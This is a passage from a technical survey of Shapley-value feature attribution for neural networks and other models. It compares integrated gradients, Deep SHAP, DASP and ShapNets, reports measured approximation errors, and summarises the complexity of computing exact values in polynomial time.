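Sundararajan and colleagues prove that integrated gradients is the only symmetric method that uses a single path, but they acknowledge that methods that average over several paths, including the Shapley value, can satisfy the same axioms. They call preferring one result over the other "somewhat subjective". Lundstrom and Razaviyayn note that later papers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they offer four new sets of axioms that uniquely identify integrated gradients within a defined class. Averaging over baselines can break symmetry, as it does in the marginal game, although Erion and colleagues claim that expected gradients preserves it.

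The practical arguments for integrated gradients are its speed and the inputs on which it evaluates the model. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, so following even one Shapley path takes about 10,000 evaluations, whereas integrated gradients needs at most a few hundred gradient calls. Shapley paths can also pass through unrealistic mixtures of the input and the baseline.

Ward and colleagues tested the second point on a model with two strongly correlated features. They trained a tree ensemble on 600 points from two clusters along the diagonal, then retrained it with 25, 100 or 200 extra points scattered over the whole area. They always used the original 600 points as baselines. With no extra points, marginal Shapley values and straight-line attributions both gave the two features nearly equal credit. With 200, the Shapley values gave the first feature up to six times as much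 credit as the second, while the straight-line attributions changed much less.

The experiment shows that the Shapley values depend more on how the model behaves away from the main data. It doesn't show that they are wrong, because the extra points gave the model more information about the true function in those regions. Integrated gradients can also depend on this behavior, even when its straight path stays within the data. If two features are always equal, f = 501x₁ − 500x₂ returns their common value. The line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) contains only realistic inputs, but integrated gradients gives (501, −500) because the gradient measures the effect of changing one feature without the other. The Shapley values are the same.

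Ward and colleagues recommend the Shapley value if features switch directly from one value to another, and the straight-line path if intermediate values make sense. This seems reasonable, but someone who wants results comparable with TreeSHAP or Kernel SHAP needs the Shapley value even for continuous features.

### What the software computes

`GradientExplainer` in `shap` and `GradientShap` in Captum implement the sampling estimator for expected gradients. The first uses 200 draws by default and the second uses 5. For x₁²x₂ with a baseline of zeros, the standard error of feature 1's attribution would be about 0.04 with 200 draws and 0.27 with 5.

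Both can also add Gaussian noise to the input being explained before each draw, though the default amount is zero. With noise, the attributions explain the average output for noisy copies of the input. For f = x² at x = 1 with a baseline of 0 and a noise standard deviation of 0.5, the attribution averages 1.25 instead of 1, because the squared noise averages 0.25.

The documentation for `GradientExplainer` states that integrated gradients differs from SHAP values and presents averaging over baselines as a way to approximate them. Captum's documentation also describes its output as approximate SHAP values, assuming independent features and a linear explanation model. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) gives a similar account of GradientSHAP, with added noise and approximately linear behavior between baseline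 and input. Linearity guarantees agreement with the marginal Shapley value, but a multilinear model is enough. Independence of the features in the data makes the marginal and conditional games equal but has no effect on the gap for x₁²x₂.

Researchers describe the relationship between these gradient methods and the Shapley value in different ways. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, define SHAP and expected gradients as separate methods and identify expected gradients with the Aumann–Shapley value. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A New Baseline Assumption of Integated Gradients Based on Shaply value*, treat the straight line used by integrated gradients as a shortcut that can make individual attributions inaccurate. They try to get closer to the Shapley value by starting the line from randomly chosen hybrids of the baseline and the input. For x₁²x₂,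 giving equal weight to hybrids with no feature present and hybrids with one feature present yields (7/12, 5/12), which halves the gap to the Shapley value.

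## How far the neural-network approximations are from the exact values

Deep SHAP and integrated gradients each equal the Shapley value under certain conditions, but most neural networks do not meet them. The size of the error depends on the network, and measuring it requires the exact values. A network with two features is small enough to work through by hand. For larger networks, researchers have measured the error by enumeration, by heavy sampling, or by building networks whose exact values take little computation.

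### One network, three sets of attributions

Suppose a network computes

f = relu(2 relu(x₁ − 1) + x₂ − 1),

and we explain the input (2, 1) with the baseline (0, 0). The output is 0 with neither feature present, 1 with only feature 1, 0 with only feature 2, and 2 with both. The exact Shapley values of the baseline game are

φ₁ = ½(1 − 0) + ½(2 − 0) = 1.5 and φ₂ = ½(0 − 0) + ½(2 − 1) = 0.5.

Deep SHAP with a single baseline applies DeepLIFT's Rescale rule to both relus. The inner relu's input goes from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is ½. The outer relu's input goes from −1 to 2 and its output from 0 to 2, so its multiplier is 2/3. Feature 1 gets 2 × ½ × 2 × 2/3 = 4/3, and feature 2 gets 1 × 2/3 = 2/3.

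Integrated gradients follows the line (2α, α) from the baseline to the input. The inner relu switches on halfway along. After that, the outer relu's input is 2(2α − 1) + α − 1 = 5α − 3, so the outer relu switches on at α = 0.6. Over the last 40% of the line, the gradient is 2 for feature 1 and 1 for feature 2. Feature 1 therefore gets 2 × 2 × 0.4 = 1.6, and feature 2 gets 1 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.4.

| Method | φ₁ | φ₂ | Sum |
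|---|---|---|---|
| Exact (baseline game) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Rescale | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2 |

All three results satisfy efficiency, so checking the total doesn't show which is correct. The two errors go in opposite directions. Sarpong and Commey's claim about Deep SHAP already failed for a single neuron. They also describe GradientSHAP as an estimator of the expected Shapley value, but it isn't one for this network.

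### Where the errors come from

Rescale uses one average slope per neuron for every coalition, but the outer relu's slope depends on which features are present. If feature 1 enters first, it raises the relu's input from −1 to 1 and the output from 0 to 1, a slope of ½. If it enters second, the input and output both rise from 0 to 2, a slope of 1. Feature 1's average slope is therefore ¾. Feature 2's slopes are 0 and 1, which average ½. Rescale uses 2/3 for both features. The inner relu causes no error because only one feature feeds into it.

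Integrated gradients uses only the gradients along the straight line from (0, 0) to (2, 1). The Shapley values depend on the outputs at the hybrid inputs (2, 0) and (0, 1), which are not on that line, so integrated gradients can differ from them.

We can make both errors as large as we like by adding c × relu(x₁ − 2x₂ − 1) to the network and increasing c. On the straight line from the baseline to the explained input, x₁ equals 2x₂, so the new relu's input is always −1. Its output there is 0, so both methods give the term no credit. At the hybrid (2, 0), the relu's input is 1, and the term adds c to the output. The exact values become (2, 0) with c = 1 and (6.5, −4.5) with c = 10, while Rescale still gives (1.33, 0.67) and integrated gradients still gives (1.6, 0.4). These methods therefore have no general limit on their error, and its size in trained networks has to be measured.

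### DASP

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (Ancona, Öztireli and Gross, 2019) proposed Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation (DASP), which accounts for the hybrids without running the network on each one. DASP relies on every coalition size having the same total weight in the Shapley formula. Feature i's attribution is therefore the average, over the sizes k = 0 to n − 1, of its expected contribution to a random coalition of k other features.

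With a baseline of zeros, DASP estimates each expected contribution as follows:

1. Take a neuron in the first layer. Each of the n − 1 other features would add its weight times its value to the neuron's sum. Call the mean of these amounts m and their variance s².
2. For a random coalition of size k, the features' part of the sum has mean km and variance ks²(n − 1 − k)/(n − 2). The last fraction is there because no feature can enter the coalition twice. DASP treats the sum as normally distributed.
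3. Pass the mean and variance of every neuron through the network, layer by layer. A linear layer multiplies means by its weights and variances by its squared weights. For a relu, a known formula gives the mean and variance of a normal variable whose negative values become zero.
4. Do this once without feature i and once with it, and subtract the two mean outputs.

(The printed pseudocode uses n in the variance formula where the draw contains only n − 1 features. It therefore gives a positive variance even when all the other features are present and nothing is random.)

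For n features, DASP takes on the order of n² passes through the network, instead of 2ⁿ. Trying only K evenly spaced coalition sizes reduces this to the order of Kn. DASP is exact in the two-feature example because there is nothing left to average over once we know whether the other feature is present.

### Where the independence assumption fails

DASP keeps a variance for each neuron but no covariances, so it treats the neurons in a layer as independent. They rarely are, because they all receive the same features.

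A network with three features, all equal to 1, computes relu(a − b + relu(x₁)), where a and b are identical neurons that each compute relu(2x₂ + 10). The network does not use feature 3. Since a and b always cancel, the output is x₁ and the exact attributions are (1, 0, 0).

To find feature 1's attribution, DASP considers coalitions of features 2 and 3. When exactly one of the two is present, chosen at random, a and b each have a variance of 1. Their true difference is always 0, but DASP gives it a variance of 2. The expected output of the last relu is then 0.56 without feature 1 and 1.20 with it, so DASP computes a contribution of 0.64 instead of 1. When neither or both are present, nothing is random and DASP correctly computes a contribution of 1. Feature 1's attribution is the average over the three coalition sizes, (1 + 0.64 + 1)/3 = 0.88.

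Features 2 and 3 correctly get 0, so the attributions add up to 0.88 although the output changes by 1. DASP therefore doesn't guarantee efficiency. In this case, checking the total would reveal the error.

### How DASP compared with the other methods

Ancona and colleagues compared DASP with Rescale, RevealCancel, integrated gradients and several other methods on three networks. They left out Deep SHAP because it is equivalent to Rescale for a fixed baseline of zeros, so their results for Rescale apply to it too. They measured the root mean squared error and rank correlation between each method's attributions and the reference values.

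| Task | Network | Features | Reference values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of Parkinson's disease | Fully connected | 18 | Exact, from 262,144 evaluations for each of 100 test samples |
| Patterns in DNA | Two convolutional layers and one dense layer | 200 | Sampling until convergence, about 800,000 iterations for each of 50 sequences |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | LeNet-5, a small convolutional network | 784 | Sampling until convergence on 50 images, about 6 million evaluations |

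Ancona and colleagues found that DASP came closer to the reference values than the backpropagation methods did on all three tasks. On the Parkinson's data, it did so even with only a few coalition sizes. Sampling methods became more accurate than DASP, but only with many more evaluations. The best backpropagation method on the DNA task used Rescale in the convolutional layers and RevealCancel in the dense layer.

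The main text plots the errors as curves without stating their values, so the study is better evidence for how the methods rank than for how large their errors are. Only the Parkinson's reference values are exact. The other two sets of reference values come from an unbiased sampling method, so their remaining error should not favor any of the approximations.

DASP's use is limited because it assumes a zero baseline. According to the 2022 review by Chen and colleagues, it makes this assumption to get a suitable input distribution. They think DASP might be adaptable to other baselines, which would let it estimate marginal Shapley values by averaging, as Deep SHAP does.

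### Networks with cheap exact values

Another approach changes the network instead of the explanation method. *Shapley Explanation Networks* (Wang, Wang and Inouye, 2021) builds networks called ShapNets from small modules that each take only a few features as input, usually two to four. A module with two features has only four coalitions, so it can compute its exact Shapley values.

A Shallow ShapNet adds up the outputs of many modules. Because the Shapley value is linear, adding up the modules' attributions gives the exact values for the whole network. With 16 features and one module for each pair, this takes 480 small evaluations, four for each of the 120 modules, compared with 65,536 evaluations of a whole network.

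However, such a network cannot represent every function. If each module takes two features, the network cannot compute the AND of three features, because no sum of functions of two features equals x₁x₂x₃.

A Deep ShapNet removes this limit by stacking layers. Each layer's attributions become the inputs of the next, so features that never share a module can still interact. The last layer's attributions add up to the prediction, but they are no longer exact Shapley values.

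*HarsanyiNet* (2023) describes a network that returns a prediction and its exact Shapley values in a single forward pass. It is named after Harsanyi dividends, which divide a game's value into pieces that each count only when every feature in a particular set is present. In the opening example, feature 1 alone has a dividend of 1, feature 2 alone has 0, and the pair has 2 − 1 − 0 = 1. The features in a set share its dividend equally, so feature 1 has a Shapley value of 1 + ½ and feature 2 has ½. If each neuron represents one dividend, computing the Shapley values takes only a few divisions and additions.

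The reported errors are between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, which is ordinary rounding error. *HarsanyiNet* also claims that the design does not constrain the interactions between features. The design can leave their size unconstrained, but it does limit their number, because n features have 2ⁿ − 1 possible dividends and a network has a limited number of neurons.

Neither kind of network helps explain an existing model, because the user would have to train a new model and the exact values would describe the new one.

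### The cost in accuracy

Wang and colleagues compared their networks with ordinary ones on two small data sets, averaging over 50 runs. They also included a generalized additive model, which adds up one function per feature, so its exact Shapley values can be read from those functions.

| Test accuracy | Yeast (8 features) | Breast cancer (30 features) |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow ShapNet (exact) | 57.7% | 95.8% |
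| Deep ShapNet (not exact) | 58.5% | 95.9% |
| Ordinary network, similar computation | 57.6% | 96.6% |
| Ordinary network, similar number of parameters | 57.5% | 97.1% |
| Generalized additive model (exact) | 59.7% | 96.9% |

The Shallow ShapNet loses no accuracy on the yeast data and about one percentage point on the breast cancer data. This is a smaller loss than suggested by the review by Chen and colleagues, which says that these networks have lower predictive accuracy than other deep models. But the additive model did better than the Shallow ShapNet on both data sets, so neither data set shows a need for interactions between features.

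A third test used simulated data with 16 features between −0.5 and 0.5. The target was the sum of their squares plus the product of all 16, with added noise. The product is the only interaction, and it is never larger than 0.5¹⁶, or about 0.000015, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05. No model could have learned the interaction from these data. The Shallow ShapNet had the lowest error, but this does not show how much the restriction reduces accuracy when interactions matter.

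On images, Wang and colleagues report results only for Deep ShapNets, which were slightly more accurate than comparable convolutional networks but much less accurate than the best models on harder data. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, a Deep ShapNet reached 82.1% accuracy, compared with 80.0% for the comparable network and 99.7% for the best model. ShapNets need roughly four times as much computation as an ordinary network with the same number of parameters.

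### Measured errors of Deep SHAP

ShapNets can also be used to measure Deep SHAP's error. Wang and colleagues ran several methods on their trained networks and compared the results with the true Shapley values for one reference input. They measured error as the average absolute error per feature, divided by the total that the attributions should add up to. For the opening example, this error would be 0.083 for Rescale and 0.05 for integrated gradients.

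| Network | Deep SHAP | Kernel SHAP, 77 samples | Kernel SHAP, default samples | The network's own attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated data, shallow | 3.88 | 0.0041 | 0.0002 | 0.00000004 |
| Simulated data, deep | 3.71 | 0.0049 | 0.0003 | 0.005 |
| Yeast, shallow | 0.516 | 0.013 | 0 | 0.0000002 |
| Yeast, deep | 0.307 | 0.015 | 0 | 0.050 |
| Breast cancer, shallow | 0.058 | 0.022 | 0.002 | 0.0001 |
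| Breast cancer, deep | 0.120 | 0.037 | 0.004 | 0.017 |

On the yeast data, Deep SHAP's average error per feature was 31% to 52% of the total to be divided among the features. Kernel SHAP had no error at its default settings, because they allow 2,064 samples and the dataset's eight features form only 256 coalitions. Even with 77 samples, Kernel SHAP was more accurate than Deep SHAP on all six networks. In a separate timing test, Kernel SHAP took about 60% longer than Deep SHAP.

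Deep SHAP's errors could be much smaller on ordinary networks, because here it was explaining ShapNets, whose modules contain operations that ordinary networks don't have. The results for the simulated data are especially odd, because the function to be learned is almost purely additive, yet the average error per feature was nearly four times the total. An implementation problem, such as an operation without a propagation rule, could explain this better than Rescale's average slopes.

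The error measure can also exaggerate errors, because it divides by the sum of the true attributions, which is close to zero when an input's prediction is close to the baseline output. A few such inputs can almost entirely determine the average error. On untrained Deep ShapNets, Kernel SHAP with its default settings had an average error of 213,000, while Deep SHAP's was 0.00003.

### Measured errors of integrated gradients

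Stiller and colleagues made more recent measurements on networks that predict physical quantities on a grid. Each grid point is a feature, and the baseline is mostly zero. They compared 50-step integrated gradients with reference values from a sampling method that used 300,000 evaluations for most problems. On their scale, an explanation that assigns zero to every feature would have an error of 1.

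| Problem | Grid points | Median error | Median correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers' equation (flow in one dimension) | 64 | 0.04 | 0.999 |
| | 256 | 0.09 | 0.997 |
| | 1,024 | 0.32 | 0.958 |
| Shallow water (waves in two dimensions) | 64 | 0.73 | 0.729 |
| | 256 | 0.46 | 0.915 |
| | 1,024 | 0.53 | 0.898 |
| Flow past a cylinder | 64 | 0.42 | 0.916 |

Integrated gradients was nearly exact for one problem and poor for another with the same number of features. Stiller and colleagues attribute its good results on most of their problems to the games being close to additive, meaning each grid point contributes about the same amount whichever others are present.

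Another of their measures supports this. It tests how well the sum of the attributions over a coalition predicts the output for that coalition. With 64 grid points, the best method reached an R² of 0.96 for Burgers' equation but only 0.57 for shallow water, so no additive explanation fits the shallow-water game well. Non-additivity doesn't account for all the error, though, since integrated gradients still had an error of 0.42 for the cylinder, where the best R² was 0.92.

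The growing error for Burgers' equation is surprising, because in theory the gap between the Shapley and Aumann–Shapley values should shrink as the grid becomes finer. Part of the measured error may come from noise in the reference values, since the sampling method that produces them has far fewer evaluations per feature when there are 1,024 features.

For yes-or-no outputs, where integrated gradients is always zero, its error was 1 on every problem in the table.

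### Ablation scores and agreement between methods

Many more studies use ablation tests, which measure how well an explanation identifies influential features, not how far it is from any Shapley value. In the opening example, all three methods rank feature 1 first, so they would score the same on an ablation test even though two of them are wrong.

Wang and colleagues ran both kinds of test. On MNIST, the attributions of a Deep ShapNet were better than those of Deep SHAP and integrated gradients for finding pixels that change the predicted digit. Deep ShapNet attributions are approximate, though, and on the smaller data sets Kernel SHAP with default settings was closer to the true Shapley values. The MNIST result therefore doesn't show that the Deep ShapNet's attributions there are close to Shapley values.

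Agreement between methods is also a poor test of accuracy. For the single neuron relu(2x₁ + x₂ − 1), Rescale, RevealCancel and integrated gradients give the same attributions, which differ from the exact Shapley values. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) groups Deep SHAP with expected gradients and finds that their attributions, unlike those of other methods, are centered on zero. This follows from averaging over baselines. In Rescale, integrated gradients and the exact baseline game, swapping the input and the baseline reverses the sign of every attribution. If inputs and baselines come from the same population, the average attribution is therefore zero whether or not the method is accurate.

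### What is unknown for large networks

Enumeration becomes impractical at about 20 to 25 features. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) raises this limit with VeriSHAP, an algorithm that computes guaranteed upper and lower bounds on the Shapley values of ordinary networks. VeriSHAP groups coalitions and uses techniques from neural-network verification to bound how much a feature can contribute to any coalition in a group. It then splits the groups until the bounds are tight enough.

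In the opening example, feature 1 contributes between 1 and 2 whether or not feature 2 is present, so its Shapley value must also be in that range. Splitting the coalitions by whether they include feature 2 gives contributions of exactly 1 and 2, which average to a Shapley value of 1.5. In a larger network, the algorithm saves computation by not splitting groups of coalitions in which the feature's contribution is constant.

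Boetius and colleagues tested VeriSHAP against enumeration on networks for tabular data, using the marginal game with 100 background rows. Enumeration was faster up to about a million coalitions, but beyond that it ran out of memory on a 48-gigabyte graphics processor. VeriSHAP found exact values for up to 2²⁵ coalitions within its ten-minute limit. On one data set with 60 features, it bounded every value to within 10% of the network's output in 13 seconds, but it found no tight bounds on three data sets with fewer features.

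It also found exact values for an MNIST network in 34 seconds, with the image divided into 64 blocks and a baseline of zeros. This result is less general than it seems from the count of 2⁶⁴ coalitions. If zero stands for black, every all-black block already equals its baseline and has no effect, so the game has fewer than 64 effective players.

Boetius and colleagues used their exact values to evaluate sampling methods such as Kernel SHAP, but their main experiments do not cover Deep SHAP or expected gradients. In other measurements of these methods, Ancona and colleagues used a zero baseline, Wang and colleagues used a single reference input, and Stiller and colleagues tested integrated gradients rather than expected gradients. None of these three groups compared Deep SHAP or expected gradients, averaged over a background set as in the usual software, with enumerated values of the marginal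 game.

For large image and language models, no exact values are available. Even getting a good reference by sampling takes a lot of computation, because each random ordering of the features requires about one model evaluation per feature.

Checking a single attribution takes much less computation. Anyone who can run the model can draw a random order of the features, run the model with the features that come before the chosen one, run it again with that feature added, and record the difference. Each draw takes two evaluations, however many features there are, and the average difference approaches the exact value as the number of draws grows. In the opening example, feature 1's contribution is 1 or 2 with equal probability, so 1,000 draws give a standard error of about 0.016, which is small enough to rule out both 1.33 and 1.6.

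## Which Shapley problems can be solved exactly in polynomial time

Linear models and trees have exact algorithms that stay fast with hundreds of features, but exact methods for ordinary neural networks can take time that doubles with each extra feature. Complexity theory explains much of this difference. For many combinations of model and game, a fast exact algorithm would also solve problems that researchers believe have no fast solution.

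### Counting problems

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of its input, such as the square or cube. Here the input includes the model, the prediction to be explained and any background data. Going through all 2ⁿ sets of n features takes longer than any fixed power of n once n is large enough.

The class #P ("sharp P") consists of problems of counting solutions, where a computer can check each proposed solution quickly. One example is counting the ways to split a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums. A problem is #P-hard if a polynomial algorithm for it would give polynomial algorithms for everything in #P. Nobody has found a polynomial algorithm for any #P-hard problem, and most researchers believe that none exists. The same is true of NP-hard problems, but they concern whether a solution exists rather than how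 many there are.

### Shapley values and the expected output

Van den Broeck, Lykov, Schleich and Suciu proved in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* that, when features are independent, a polynomial-time algorithm for computing a model's expected output gives one for computing its Shapley values, and vice versa.

By the efficiency property, the Shapley values add up to f(x) minus the expected output, so subtracting their sum from f(x) gives the expected output.

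The opposite direction uses Owen's diagonal formula. Let each feature be present with probability q. A present feature takes its explained value, and an absent one is drawn from its usual distribution. If p is the usual probability of the explained value, the feature takes that value with probability q + (1 − q)p. The features are still independent, so the expected value of the game at q is the expected output of the same model with adjusted probabilities.

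Feature i's attribution is the integral over q of the expected output with feature i fixed at its explained value minus the expected output with feature i drawn from its usual distribution. This difference is a polynomial in q of degree at most n − 1, so its values at n points determine it. Each attribution therefore requires 2n expected outputs instead of 2ⁿ values of v(S). The published proof uses the same adjusted probabilities but finds the total for each coalition size by solving a system of linear equations.

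For example, suppose the AND model is explained at (1,1), with two independent features that each equal 1 half the time, and feature 2 is present with probability q. With feature 1 present, the expected output is the probability that x₂ = 1, which is (1 + q)/2. With feature 1 absent, it is half of that. The difference rises linearly from 1/4 at q = 0 to 1/2 at q = 1, so its average is 3/8, the correct attribution for feature 1.

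The expected output is easy to compute for linear models and trees. For a linear model, it is the output at the feature means. For a tree, the probability of reaching a leaf is a product with one factor for each feature on the path, so we multiply each leaf's output by its probability and add the results. For a sum of trees, we add the expected outputs of the individual trees.

The same argument works for a single baseline if absent features take their baseline values with certainty. Averaging the resulting Shapley values over the rows of a background set then solves the marginal game, even if the features are correlated in the data.

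### Why a logistic probability is hard

A logistic regression is a single neuron with a sigmoid (S-shaped) activation function. Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that computing its expected probability is #P-hard even if every feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Their proof uses an expected probability to count the ways to split a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums.

A logistic model with coefficients m, 2m and 3m and an intercept of −3.5m can be used to count the ways to split the numbers 1, 2 and 3 into two groups with equal totals. Each input selects some of the numbers. If m is large, the probability is almost 1 when the selected numbers add up to more than 3, half the total, and almost 0 otherwise. Three of the eight selections exceed 3, so the expected output is almost exactly 3/8. Each of these three leaves out numbers that add up to less than 3, so six selections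 belong to unequal splits. The other two, {3} and {1, 2}, form an equal split. The expected output therefore determines the number of equal splits, and the same construction works for any list of whole numbers with an even total.

The equivalence implies that computing exact Shapley values for a logistic regression's predicted probability is also #P-hard. The same is true for networks with sigmoid neurons, because logistic regression is the simplest such network.

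The difficulty depends on the scale of the output. The log-odds have the closed form for linear models. The odds, p/(1 − p), are a product with one factor per feature, and Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues (2026), in *QuadraSHAP*, give a polynomial algorithm for such products. If v(S) is the product of factors uⱼ over the features in S, Owen's formula becomes

φᵢ = (uᵢ − 1) ∫₀¹ ∏ (1 − q + quⱼ) dq, with the product over all j other than i.

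The integrand is a polynomial of degree at most n − 1. Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a rule for choosing points and weights, integrates it exactly with about n/2 points. For a survival model with 396,065 features, computing each explanation this way took about five minutes on a graphics processor.

For the earlier logistic example with log-odds 2x₁ + 4x₂, the factors are e² and e⁴, and the odds attributions at (1,1) are about 177.6 and 224.8. Feature 1 gets 33% of the total on the log-odds scale, 44% on the odds scale and 40% on the probability scale. Odds attributions therefore can't replace probability attributions, even though they are fast to compute.

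### Hardness with a single baseline

The equivalence allows any probabilities for the features, so it doesn't show whether the baseline game might be easier. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, proved that the baseline game is still hard for several kinds of model.

Their proof for networks uses weighted voting. Suppose three parties have 26 votes each, a fourth has 22, and a motion needs 51. The other parties can supply 0, 26, 52 or 78 votes, so adding the fourth party's 22 never changes the result. The fourth party is therefore a dummy, even though it has almost as many votes as each of the others. No known polynomial algorithm decides in general whether a party is a dummy.

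A network with two relus can reproduce any such vote. Let xⱼ be 1 if party j votes for the motion, and let z be the total number of votes in favor minus the number required. Since votes are whole numbers, relu(z + 1) − relu(z) is 1 if the motion passes and 0 if it fails. With an input of all ones and a baseline of all zeros, a party's attribution is zero exactly when it is a dummy. An algorithm that computed exact attributions for such networks in polynomial time would therefore also find dummies in polynomial time. A single sigmoid neuron with large enough coefficients also works, because its output is always close to 0 or 1. Marzouk and colleagues give the construction for sigmoid networks and recurrent relu networks.

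They also show that the difficulty depends on how the trees are combined, and that a majority vote makes the problem NP-hard. Given m conditions such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", it is NP-hard to find out whether some input meets them all. For each condition, we build a tree that votes 1 if the condition holds and an extra feature is 1, and votes 0 otherwise. We then add m − 1 trees that always vote 0, so the majority vote is 1 only if all m conditions hold and the extra feature is 1. The extra feature's attribution is positive exactly when some input meets all the conditions.

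We can compute exact attributions in polynomial time if we add up the same trees' outputs instead of taking a majority vote. This is why the tree algorithms explain sums and averages rather than the winning class. Exact attributions for a boosted tree model's probability are also hard to compute, because trees with one split each can reproduce a logistic regression. The rescale rule avoids this difficulty by converting log-odds attributions into approximate probability attributions.

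### Logical circuits

In *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations*, Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2021) extended the positive result for trees to a larger class of models. These models are circuits that combine binary features with AND, OR and NOT gates and have two properties:

- Decomposable: the inputs to an AND gate depend on different features.
- Deterministic: no two inputs to an OR gate can be 1 at the same time.

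If the features are independent, we can compute the probability that such a circuit outputs 1 by going through its gates once. We multiply probabilities at AND gates, add them at OR gates, and subtract from 1 at NOT gates. For example, x₁ OR x₂ is not deterministic because both inputs can be 1, but we can rewrite it as the deterministic circuit x₁ OR (x₂ AND NOT x₁). If each feature is 1 half the time, this circuit outputs 1 with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4.

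A tree with outputs 0 and 1 also fits this pattern, because each input reaches only one leaf. But a circuit can be exponentially smaller than any tree for the same function, so the result covers models far too large to write as trees. The algorithm works upwards through the circuit and keeps one total per coalition size at each gate.

If either property is missing, the problem is #P-hard. One example is formulas that join AND terms with OR, such as (x₁ AND x₂) OR (x₂ AND x₃), where both terms can be true at once. For these formulas, under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time randomized algorithm can guarantee a small relative error in the attributions. Even deciding which of two features has the larger attribution is hard.

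Sampling still gives a small absolute error. Every marginal contribution lies between −1 and 1, so 10,000 independent draws give a standard error of at most 0.01, regardless of the number of features. That error may still be too large to rank two features with similar attributions or to tell a tiny attribution from zero.

### Why the conditional game is harder

The conditional game can be hard even for a model that returns a single feature. Van den Broeck and colleagues consider a naive Bayes distribution, in which one feature is a common cause and the others are independent once its value is known. Suppose the cause is a disease, the other features are symptoms, and the model returns whether the disease is present. If S contains only symptoms, v(S) is the probability of the disease given those symptoms, which is a logistic function of their combined evidence. The number-splitting argument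 therefore applies again, and deciding whether the disease's attribution exceeds a given threshold is NP-hard.

They also proved that computing Shapley values for the conditional game is #P-hard when the distribution is a table of data, even though finding any one v(S) takes a single pass through the rows. For the model f = x₁, v(S) is the number of rows that match the explained input on S and have x₁ = 1, divided by the number that match on S.

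The numerators alone would be easy to add up. A row that agrees with the explained input on some of the features matches it on every subset of those features, and we can count the subsets of each size with a formula. But the denominator depends on how many other rows match the input on the same subset, so we can't treat each row separately.

Path-dependent TreeSHAP is fast because it solves an easier game that avoids this division. It cannot be corrected to solve the conditional game exactly in polynomial time unless every problem in #P has a polynomial-time algorithm. A tree only about twice the size of a data table can store the whole table, so a corrected version would also solve the #P-hard problem.

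These proofs use discrete features. They do not settle whether a linear model with Gaussian features really needs the 2ⁿ matrix inversions described earlier.

### Tensor trains and narrow networks

*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) studies models that represent a huge table of outputs as a combination of small tables. In a tensor train, each feature's value selects a matrix, and multiplying the matrices in order gives the output. For instance, if each feature value x selects the matrix with rows (1, x) and (0, 1), the top right entry of the product is the sum of the features.

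If the features are independent, we can compute the expected output by replacing each matrix with its average and multiplying as before. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* gives a polynomial algorithm for the marginal game that also works when the data distribution is itself a tensor train, which allows correlated features. With enough parallel processors, the time grows only as a power of log n. Linear models and sums of trees can be written as tensor trains, so both results apply to them too. For linear models, the more general distributions make little difference because the closed form needs only the feature means. The problem becomes #P-hard if the small tables can be connected in any pattern instead of a chain.

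The same paper examines binarized networks, whose weights and activations are all −1 or 1. Computing exact attributions is hard even with a single hidden layer, but takes polynomial time if the width (the number of neurons per layer) is fixed.

Width matters because, as the features are processed one at a time, the algorithm has to store only a running count for each neuron in the first layer. If each neuron's threshold is at most R, the number of combinations of counts grows roughly as R to the power of the width. With R = 10, this is 1,000 for three neurons and 10²⁰ for twenty. Extra layers add much less work because they depend only on the first layer's outputs. A fixed width doesn't help in general with a sigmoid neuron, because its weights can have many digits, so its running total can take exponentially many values.

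### What hardness does not rule out

A hardness result concerns the worst cases in a class of models as they grow, so it doesn't show that a particular network is difficult to explain. For example, a network with 15 features has only 32,768 feature sets, however complicated its layers are.

Larger models can be easy too. Suppose a logistic model has 40 binary features and coefficients that are multiples of 0.01 between −1 and 1. Its roughly one trillion feature sets produce at most 4,001 different scores. We can compute one feature's exact probability attribution, with a baseline of zeros, from a table of about 160,000 entries that counts the sets of the other 39 features by size and score. The hard cases for logistic models require coefficients with many more digits.

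VeriSHAP, an algorithm by Boetius and colleagues, can take exponential time in the worst case, but it finishes in one step for a linear model. It can also finish early for a ReLU network if a feature's contribution becomes linear after a few splits of the coalitions.

Another option is to fit a simpler model and compute its Shapley values exactly. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) fits a tensor network whose connections follow a graph, and computes the network's Shapley values in polynomial time if the graph is close enough to a tree and the network's tables stay small. The values are exact for the fitted network, but their error for the original model depends on how well the network fits it. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) lists other model classes with exact algorithms, including Gaussian processes and graph neural networks.

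### The results by model and game

In this table, "hard" means that a polynomial-time algorithm for the problem would give one for every problem in NP, and "open" means that none of the works discussed here settles the case. In the conditional column, the distribution is a table of data. The hard entries in that column follow from the theorem in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, which applies to any class that contains, for each feature, a model that depends only on that feature.

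| What is explained | Baseline | Marginal, with a background set | Conditional | Source for baseline and marginal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Polynomial | Polynomial | Hard | Marzouk and colleagues |
| Tree, or a sum or average of trees | Polynomial | Polynomial | Hard | Marzouk and colleagues |
| Deterministic and decomposable circuit | Polynomial | Polynomial | Hard | Arenas and colleagues, with averaging over baselines |
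| Tensor train | Polynomial | Polynomial | Hard | *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* |
| Odds from a logistic model | Polynomial | Polynomial | Hard | Mohammadi and colleagues |
| Binarized network of fixed width | Polynomial | Polynomial | Open | *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* |
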